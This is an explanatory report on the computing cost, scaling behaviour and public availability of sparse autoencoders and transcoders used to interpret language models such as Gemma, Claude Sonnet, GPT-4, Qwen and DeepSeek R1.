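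OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE was too big for one GPU, so Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts. After each part had computed its own latents, the GPUs had to exchange results to find the k largest overall. The team also wrote sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the latents set to zero. A training step consists of about six matrix multiplications of equal size, and only the first, which computes the strength of every latent, has to cover the whole dictionary. Skipping the zeros in the other five can cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to six. Without these improvements, training at the largest sizes could have been ten times slower.

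Even so, OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train this SAE until it stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Each token also takes more compute in a wider SAE, so the total compute grows roughly as the width to the power 1.65, and doubling the width slightly more than triples it.

### From one SAE to two thousand

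Most of the compute in Gemma Scope came from training SAEs repeatedly. The table shows how the compute adds up for the SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The FLOPs are estimates, and five sparsity levels is an approximate average for the whole release.

| SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B | Number of SAEs | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One site, one sparsity level | 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
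| All three sites in one layer | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| All 42 layers | 126 | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Five sparsity levels | 630 | 2.8 × 10²² |

The same calculation for every model, width and layer in the release gives a total of about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the total derived from Google DeepMind's percentages. The 630 SAEs in the last row account for nearly half of it. The SAEs with a million latents account for another 30% or so, although the team trained them at only six sites. On Gemma 2 9B, each of these took sixteen times as much compute as an SAE in the table, because it had eight times as many latents and trained on twice as many tokens. Running the Gemma models accounts for less than 2% of the total. At the measured TPUv3 speed, training every SAE in the release would have occupied a thousand chips for about 11 days.

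A team can save a lot of resources by covering fewer combinations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes only two SAEs for each layer of seven Qwen models, whereas Gemma Scope has nearly 30 per layer for Gemma 2 9B.

Finding good settings can take more GPU time than the final training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at a much smaller scale, trained a typical single-layer transcoder in about 3 hours on one H200 GPU. Their runs and trials at one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, while five complete sets of transcoders for all the model's layers took about 140.

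### Finding examples for every latent

To name latents, researchers need examples of the text that activates them. For each latent, Anthropic wanted the tokens that activate it most strongly, a random sample of other tokens that activate it, and how strongly it activates on the words around each of these tokens. The team searched 100 million tokens to find these examples for millions of latents.

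A single job soon could no longer handle this, so the team split both the text and the latents into parts. Each job processes one part of the text for one group of latents and keeps the strongest examples and ten times as many random ones. A second round of jobs combines each latent's results across the whole dataset.

Getting the surrounding words was harder because the examples for any group of latents are scattered at random through the stored activations, so a job could not easily read only what it needed. Anthropic added another pass in which each job reads one part of the activations and sorts what it finds into a separate file for each group of latents. A final job for each group then opens that group's file, computes the strengths and writes the data for the web page that researchers look at.

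For the SAE in the table, computing every latent's strength on 100 million tokens would take only about 0.2% of the FLOPs used in training, but moving the data is difficult.

Naming the latents also takes computing power. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge for one of their interpretability tests. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents in its main release, so making even one call per latent would take several hundred times as many calls.

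### Gemma Scope 2 and the cost of many layers

Google DeepMind released a larger set in December 2025, although its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had by then given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The set covers five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and training over a trillion parameters, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement for general readers.

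*Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) lists SAEs at three sites in every layer of every model, and transcoders for every layer. Most come in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model have a wider selection, with up to a million latents. Each SAE and transcoder also has a second version for the chat model, which the team made by training the first version further on conversations.

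Google DeepMind did not publish the total compute in the paper or the announcement, and the parameter count, stated as "over a trillion", is too imprecise to determine it. If each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, as was usual in the first release, a trillion parameters would take about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, somewhat less than the first release took. But the actual count could be much higher. One SAE with 256,000 latents on the largest model has about 2.8 billion parameters, so covering three sites and 62 layers at two sparsity levels takes about a trillion parameters for that width and model alone.

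The set also includes dictionaries that span several layers, and the resources they require grow much faster. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent helps predict the MLP output of its own layer and every later one, and it needs a separate decoder direction for each. In a model with L layers, latents in the first layer need L directions, those in the second need L − 1, and so on. The decoder therefore has L(L + 1)/2 blocks, and doubling the number of layers makes it about four times as large.

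The cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers. It therefore has 36 encoder blocks and 666 decoder blocks, each with about 134 million parameters, for a total of about 94 billion. That is more than ten times as many as the model it is meant to explain. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, would have about 10 billion. Cross-layer transcoders are much easier to train on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training them, reports about 5 hours on eight H100 GPUs for one on GPT-2 and about 17.5 hours for one on Llama-3.2-1B.

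Sparse kernels help more here than they do for a single-layer SAE, because the decoder is much larger than the encoder. Only 360 of the 1.2 million latents in the ByteDance transcoder are active on each token. By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, skipping the others reduces the arithmetic from about 1.1 trillion FLOPs per token to about 20 billion, a factor of 55. The time per training step on 128 GPUs fell by much less, from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. A large part of that gain came from dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently, which nearly halved the time before the team skipped any arithmetic. The FLOP count leaves out the time spent fetching scattered pieces of a huge matrix from memory and sending results between GPUs.

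At the faster speed, a full training run would take about 39 hours on the 128 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 14,000 at the slower speed. Even so, Zhuo and colleagues say that the compute needed kept them from training anything larger.

It is less clear how much sparse kernels contributed to Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues write in their introduction that the kernels made the arithmetic grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. In an appendix, they write that they experimented with the kernels but released only JumpReLU SAEs, for which they found no benefit at their scale. They add that they typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with a relative of TopK that suits the kernels, then converted them to JumpReLU. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the team still had to split the decoder across many chips.

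McDougall and colleagues also saved time by building multi-layer dictionaries out of trained single-layer ones. Joining SAEs from different layers gave many near-duplicates, because a concept often persists from one layer to the next. So they worked upwards from the earliest layer, and whenever they chose a latent, they excluded the latents in later layers that responded most strongly to its direction. Training then began with many latents active on each token and reduced that number to the target over 50,000 steps. In the example they show, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer latents were already good approximations. The paper does not report how much compute this saved.

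Only the two smallest Gemma 3 models have cross-layer transcoders. The larger models have crosscoders, which are relatives of the SAE that rebuild activations at several layers together. These crosscoders are limited to four layers, which need 10 decoder blocks. Covering all 62 layers of the largest model would need 1,953.

### What a probe or a steering vector costs

A steering vector can come from two words, such as "Anger" and "Calm". A linear probe needs more text, but a thousand labelled passages may be enough for a simple concept. The table gives rough estimates for Gemma 2 9B, assuming ten tokens for each of the steering vector's two prompts and a hundred for each passage. The figures for the single SAE include running the model to produce activations.

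| Method | Estimated compute (FLOPs) | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from two short prompts | 4 × 10¹¹ | under 1 megabyte |
| Linear probe from 1,000 passages | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 14 megabytes |
| One SAE with 131,072 latents | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | about 100 TiB |
| All of Gemma Scope | over 6 × 10²² | about 20 PiB |

Almost all of the probe's cost comes from running the model on the passages. Fitting the probe itself takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

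The SAE takes about 100,000 times as much compute as the probe, but it also provides 131,072 latents. That is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per latent, slightly less than the probe takes. Training an SAE could therefore be a reasonable use of compute for someone who will use most of the latents as detectors, but it is inefficient for someone who needs only one. Large numbers of probes also require substantial compute. In one set of evaluations, Shabalin and Piotrowski spent about 75 GPU-hours on recording activations and several thousand CPU-hours on training probes.

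Staff time is harder to compare, because none of the three laboratories has published how many hours its projects took. Most of the work for a probe is collecting and labelling examples, whereas an SAE requires people to build the pipeline first and interpret the latents afterwards. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024 and was hiring engineers. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors, and its credits list separate work on the training code, data loading, JumpReLU design, evaluations and a library for adapting the code to new Gemma models.

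Much of that work carried over to the second release. McDougall did most of the project, using a training codebase adapted from the one his colleagues had written for the first release. But the team had to record all the activations again, because Gemma 3 was a new family of models.

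## What does extra computing power buy?

A laboratory can use extra compute to make an SAE wider or to train it on more tokens. Before training their largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tried many smaller combinations of width and training length. The compute for a run is proportional to the product of the two, so the team could see which combination gave the lowest training loss for each amount of compute. That loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same proportion. The best width and training length also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The team used these relationships, known as scaling laws, to choose the training length of the 34-million-latent SAE.

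### How far the error falls

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 until they stopped improving and fitted a formula to the results. It gives the fraction of variance unexplained, L, for an SAE with n latents of which k are active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, this simplifies to

L(n) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

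The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the width doubles. The second doesn't depend on width, so widening the SAE can't reduce the error below it. The formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. That improvement takes nearly 100 times as much compute, because wider SAEs also need more training tokens. Larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as the width increases.

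Gains were similarly slow on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that increasing the number of latents from about 16,000 to 128,000 raised the explained variance from 65% to 72%. The curve they fitted levels off at 76%.

It is also debatable whether a lower error justifies the extra compute. Researchers train an SAE for its latents and have little use for the reconstruction, whereas a company training a language model wants the predictions that the loss measures. Gao and colleagues therefore call it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs for the lowest error possible with a given amount of compute. They argue that comparing the error of SAEs with different widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. Picking one latent out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information,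 compared with about 24 for one out of 16 million. With 32 active latents, the wider SAE can therefore convey up to 128 more bits about each activation, even if its latents are no more meaningful to a person.

In the team's tests on GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally had latents that matched known concepts better and were easier to describe with simple word patterns. Ablating a single latent in a wider SAE also tended to affect fewer of the model's possible next tokens. These results are better evidence that width helps than reconstruction error is, although they come from a very small model.

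### Latents that never fire

Part of a large dictionary can go unused. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies their percentages of dead latents, and the one for the GPT-4 SAE, to the dictionary widths.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
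| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The large Claude SAE has 8 times as many latents as the medium one, but only about 4.3 times as many live latents. Unless the training code skips them, dead latents take as much arithmetic as live ones. The count may slightly overstate the number of dead latents, though, because a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million.

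Without precautions, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, so that it first responded to the direction it helped reconstruct. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The GPT-4 SAE ended up with more live latents than the largest Claude SAE, which had twice as many latents in total.

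Later work explained why some latents are dead before training even starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a latent's raw signal into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here w is the latent's encoder weights and μ is the average activation. The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of the activation is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts at about −10 on every token, so almost nothing in the text can raise it above zero. The auxiliary loss does little for such latents, but subtracting μ from every activation before training prevents the problem.

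Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. Dead latents were most common in SAEs trained on models of proteins and images. The average activation can't fully explain Anthropic's figures, because all three Claude SAEs were trained on the same layer and so had the same average.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

The best argument for more live latents is that small dictionaries miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this with lists of known concepts. They gave Sonnet a short phrase ending in a name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

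Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. To learn what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Names that were common in the training text nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones usually did not. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is around once in 12 million tokens.

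By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, roughly 85 times as many as the largest Claude SAE had. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow by the same factor. Compute would then grow by a factor of about 85 × 85, or more than 7,000.

The rule comes from three SAEs on one layer, and a concept without its own latent may still be represented by several latents together. The team points out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The SAE's training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the test can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training data from the effect of its frequency in the SAE's. If the frequency in the SAE's data is the one that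 matters, a team interested in one subject could train the SAE on more text about it instead of widening the whole dictionary.

Rare concepts also limit a promising way to save storage, which is to train repeatedly on a smaller set of activations. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE with about 16,000 latents learned nearly as well from 20 to 40 million activations, replayed many times, as from 1.28 billion fresh ones. Each doubling of the width roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed. They say replay typically cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64. But replay can't supply a concept that the stored activations lack. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs with probability p per token would be absent from U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. For a one-in-a-billion concept and 320 million activations, the upper end of what their widest SAE needed, that is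 about 73%. Missing such a concept would barely change the average reconstruction error.

Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They judge that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model, which they call untenable. They did not calculate this, because they have no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and don't know how they could tell that they had found them all. Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 9B for a fraction of that model's training compute, but most of its dictionaries had 131,072 latents or fewer. Templeton and colleagues suggested looking for SAEs that learn rare features from less data, or that use only part of a huge dictionary at a time.

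### When one concept takes many latents

The estimates above assume that a new latent usually represents a new concept. That may not hold for continuous concepts. In activation space, the days of the week form a loop, and years, temperatures and colours form curves or surfaces. Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing latents among features. They rank features from most to least common and assume that the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). An ordinary feature, which is either present or absent, needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A feature manifold can keep benefiting from more latents, each covering a smaller part of it, and its loss falls as n^−β with n latents.

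If the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are ordinary, the gain from adding one more latent to the manifold is proportional to βn^−(1+β), where n is the number of latents it already has. Giving feature number i its first latent gains about i^−(1+α) on the same scale. The best division of latents between the manifold and the other features makes the two gains equal. When β is much smaller than α, the manifold's loss falls so slowly that each added latent still reduces it a little, and because the feature is so common, that small reduction outweighs the gain from finding a rare feature.

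In their simulation with α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents go to the one manifold. The equation gives nearly the same answer with β = 0.05, which is about the value the researchers measured for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. With these values of α and β, doubling the width increases the number of features found by only about 62%.

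Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. Some of their evidence suggests the problem is milder in practice. Real features vary in strength, unlike points on a hollow sphere. When they added this variation, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also checked some Gemma Scope SAEs for clusters of latents with nearly identical directions, which a manifold covered by many latents should produce, and found few.

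Real SAEs do seem to use more latents on continuous concepts than they need. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. A small fixed group of latents could in principle reconstruct each concept's manifold, but the SAEs spread each one over a larger and partly redundant set. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, responding to the final digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting these latents one at a time could easily miss that they belong to the same concept. This supports a mild form of the problem, but these SAEs had only 8 or 16 latents per activation entry, so they can't show what happens at 100 million latents.

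### The error that remains

Curved manifolds might also help explain the floor in the scaling law. Gao and colleagues, who had not expected a floor at first, suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that an SAE can hardly compress.

An SAE builds each activation from a few straight directions, so it can only approximate a curve. More latents make the approximation finer, but how many are needed depends on the number of dimensions. If each point uses only its nearest latent, halving the gaps around a circle takes twice as many latents, while halving them over a six-dimensional surface takes about 64 times as many.

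Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Extra width helped less in layers where the activations formed more strongly curved shapes. It helped little in Gemma's middle layers, and Anthropic had trained its Claude SAEs in the middle of the model. A scaling law from one layer may therefore be unreliable for estimating the compute needed to cover a whole model.

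Because curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, the researchers also built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as SAE width increased, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. The evidence from Gemma is thinner because most layers had SAEs of only two widths. The researchers could estimate an error floor at just six layers, where it was higher when the curvature was higher. They conclude that the remaining error shrinks only slowly over the widths people can train, but they don't claim that it would persist in an infinitely wide SAE.

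### Splitting and absorption

Extra width can also split a concept into several latents, which is called feature splitting. The smallest Claude SAE has one latent for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. In the two larger SAEs, Templeton and colleagues also found earthquake latents that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest, so some of the extra width went to new concepts.

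The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a model has. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In its tests on small networks trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features, the count levelled off as the SAEs got wider if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept growing because the SAEs kept splitting the same features into finer pieces.

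Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. It happens when a general latent stops firing on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires instead. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction g and "snake" as a perpendicular direction s, both of length 1, and the activation for the word "snake" is g + s. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly with two latents at strength 1, which gives an L1 penalty proportional to 2. But a single "snake" latent that points along g + s can also reconstruct it exactly, at strength 1.41. Training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower, and the "starts with S" latent then stays silent on "snake". Testing the "starts with S" latent on other words would not reveal this gap.

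Wider dictionaries have more specific latents that can take over from general ones. More varied training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. Koriagin and colleagues measured absorption at three widths, and at two of them it increased as the SAEs saw more distinct activations, even though reconstruction improved.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent this. Their training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first thousand latents, the first four thousand and the whole set. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents. If the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent, its squared error on the word "snake" is 1 when the "starts with S" latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. The general latent therefore has to keep firing, and the later groups can add detail.

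*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test on Gemma 2 2B with about 40 latents active per token. Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents, needed three. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less well, as expected from a method that blocks an efficient shortcut.

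Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). However, in tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs were especially prone to dead latents when few latents were active per token, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of the latents counted as dead still fired, but extremely rarely.

### High scores on untrained models

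Researchers rely on automated scores to judge millions of latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They kept the original embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) in some copies and randomized them in others.

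A language model wrote explanations for a sample of 100 latents from each SAE, then used them to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the token no longer had a consistent representation. The SAEs from this control scored close to chance.

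A random network can still pass along information about which word it has received, and an SAE can turn this information into an easily explained latent for that word. Latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

This helps explain the apparent conflict with Bricken and colleagues' test on shuffled weights, where people could interpret little besides single-token latents. An automated score gives such latents full credit. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and random versions of their models narrowed as the models grew.

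Neither low reconstruction error nor a high average explanation score is therefore enough to justify a larger SAE. The researchers recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random models, and measuring how abstract the latents are. The result casts less doubt on Anthropic's clamping experiments, because changing a latent in them had sensible effects on a trained model's output. It matters more for Anthropic's test of rare concepts, which used elements, cities, animals and foods that a single word could identify, so a latent that detected only the word might have passed. Running the same test on a randomized copy of Sonnet would show how much of the extra coverage from wider dictionaries reflects what the model has learned rather than just vocabulary.

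## Who can do this research outside the large laboratories?

Only Anthropic can run that test, because nobody outside the company has access to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and a research grant would not give them that access. For a model that anyone can download, the barriers include the compute and storage needed to train SAEs and the engineering needed to use them, but researchers can rely on someone else for both.

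### What Anthropic and OpenAI released

Templeton and colleagues describe Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They did not report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. Readers can browse examples of text that activates the latents, but Anthropic did not release the SAEs. An SAE's decoder has one row for each entry of the activation, so releasing the SAEs would have revealed the number of entries, which Anthropic withheld and AIZI could only estimate.

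OpenAI released its training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing latents from GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but it did not release the GPT-4 SAE. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the GPT-2 small work but can only browse the GPT-4 latents.

Browsing is enough for some criticism. AIZI based his complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge latent on a plot that Anthropic had published. But he could not search the largest Claude SAE for the 15 safety-related latents that seemed to be missing from it. He could not have done a full search even with the SAE's weights, because only Anthropic can produce the activations to run through it.

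### Paying once for everyone

With open models, one organization can train the SAEs and let everyone else download them. Google DeepMind used eight chips for a day to train a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The SAE fits in a file of about 3.8 gigabytes, so each additional user costs Google almost nothing. Someone who downloads it still has to run Gemma, but computing the latents adds only about 5% to the arithmetic.

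McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 under a licence that lets anyone reuse and modify the SAEs if they give credit. They also included some SAEs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training, so outsiders can check how much of a dictionary depends on chance without training another SAE.

Researchers who download an SAE still have to work out what its latents mean, and finding examples for millions of latents is a large job. Much of that work now happens at Neuronpedia, a public website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. It began as a game in which players explained the neurons of GPT-2 small. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he dropped the game in early 2024 to host data and tools for researchers. By March 2025 the site's public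 data covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and other concepts, with over 50 million explanations.

Neuronpedia lets visitors type in a sentence, see which latents fire and steer some of the models from a web browser, with "no setup and no GPU", according to its *Introduction*. People who prefer to write code can use the SAELens software library to load an SAE by name for each layer of Qwen3.5-27B, as listed on Decode Research's documentation page *qwen3.5-27b*. These services depend on donors, however, and Neuronpedia's donors include Anthropic.

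### Who uses the released SAEs

The landing page for Gemma Scope 2 shows no download count, so published work is better evidence of use. In announcing the second release, Google DeepMind credited the first with enabling research on hallucination, identifying secret information in a model, and training safer models. ARENA, a course for people entering technical AI safety research, included exercises based on the 2024 SAEs, and Google DeepMind said the course would switch to the new ones.

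Critics of SAEs have been among the main beneficiaries of publicly released SAEs and transcoders, since few university groups could have trained hundreds of SAEs to study their flaws. Zaher and colleagues took every SAE in their study of curvature from Gemma Scope, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared public transcoders with neurons. A Stanford group used Gemma Scope for AxBench, which compares SAEs with simpler ways of steering a model. Lin added the AxBench results to Neuronpedia alongside the SAEs that the paper criticizes.

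Outside researchers have also repeated experiments from closed models on open ones. OpenAI reported a "misaligned persona" latent in GPT-4o, whose activations only OpenAI can read. Andy Arditi and a co-author named Chen reproduced the result on Qwen and Llama models, and Neuronpedia hosts their latents. Repeating an experiment on other models can show that a finding is general, but it can't reveal a mistake in the original measurement.

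### Open SAEs on other models

In October 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The largest open suite from a Chinese company is *Qwen-Scope*, by Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 544 SAEs, counted across layers and sparsity levels, on models of up to 35 billion parameters. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen team found a strongly active latent for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

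A separate group at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology worked on a smaller scale. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe training SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs. They covered three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They promised to release the code and weights in the months after publication.

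Individuals have also trained whole suites of SAEs. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* releases one for each of the 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers an even newer model with 64 SAEs trained only on text about coding. Their latents help choose what information to feed a small "draft" model, which speeds up a larger model by predicting its next tokens.

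Most of the SAEs on very large models come from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's models, and Goodfire trained the larger model's SAE on layer 50. In 2025 the company released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights alone would not fit on eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. For researchers who can't run the model, the download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, includes databases of the text that activates each latent most strongly.

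Goodfire found steering behaviour in R1 that it had not seen in other models. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", usually as part of a stock sentence restating the user's question. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering from the first word failed, while steering after the stock sentence worked. The researchers suspect that R1 treats the sentence as part of the prompt. On some latents, steering too strongly made R1 return to its normal behaviour before it became incoherent. The researchers had not yet tested either effect systematically.

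The largest model in this group is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models. SGLang is fast partly because it merges tokens from unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks, so the engineers had to track where every activation came from. Kimi is also split across eight GPUs. The engineers read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results for a layer, so they didn't have to assemble the pieces themselves.

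Ten groups of eight GPUs, each group processing 14,000 tokens a second, finished in six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same machines. The six-hour run used about 480 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the SAE. Goodfire did not release the SAE with the post.

| Model | Parameters | SAEs | Layers | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 1, unreleased | one | Goodfire |
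| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 2 | one | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 | one | Goodfire |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 1.7 to 35 billion | 544 | all | Qwen team, for *Qwen-Scope* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 60 | all | Kruger |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 64 | all | an independent developer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 256 | all | Fudan University, for *Llama Scope* |

A model's size alone does not prevent outside researchers from studying it. Their work on the largest models covers only one layer, and Anthropic and OpenAI also studied only one layer.

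### Cheaper ways to train

The simplest way to reduce compute is to train on fewer tokens. Each SAE in the Qwen3.8 suite was trained on 110 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for most Gemma Scope SAEs. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, all 64 SAEs in the Qwen3.8 suite together took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 40% of what one Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents took. A single small SAE takes far less. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* reports recording the activations and training an SAE with 16,384 latents in about four hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming.

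Dictionaries like these will miss many rare concepts, and narrow training data can also make their reconstructions worse. The coding suite's developer trained each SAE on 50 million tokens and then on 60 million more. The versions from after the first 50 million were better at reconstructing activations from the model's reasoning text.

Other methods reduce memory use without narrowing the SAE. Goodfire stores numbers at lower precision during training, which makes each step faster and reduces the memory it needs. It also tested recomputation, in which the program discards intermediate results and calculates them again when they are needed. For an SAE with 524,288 latents, recomputation cut memory from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB and made each step take 1.39 times as long. With 786,432 latents, memory fell from 66.8 to 34.2 GiB and each step took 1.31 times as long. The wider SAE with recomputation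 needs less memory than the narrower one without it, which matters to a group with one or two GPUs and plenty of time.

To see how the savings affected quality, Goodfire compared 72 matched SAEs. The savings barely reduced performance on 113 classification tasks, but they increased reconstruction error on rare tokens with unusually large activations. A group that checked only the standard benchmark would have missed this increase.

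Outside researchers can also start from someone else's SAE. McDougall and colleagues report that their chat-model SAEs trained faster when they started from the base-model ones, and they cite earlier work in which most latents carried over without being relearned. An outsider with a fine-tuned version of Gemma can do the same with the public weights. Replaying stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did, also saves disk space.

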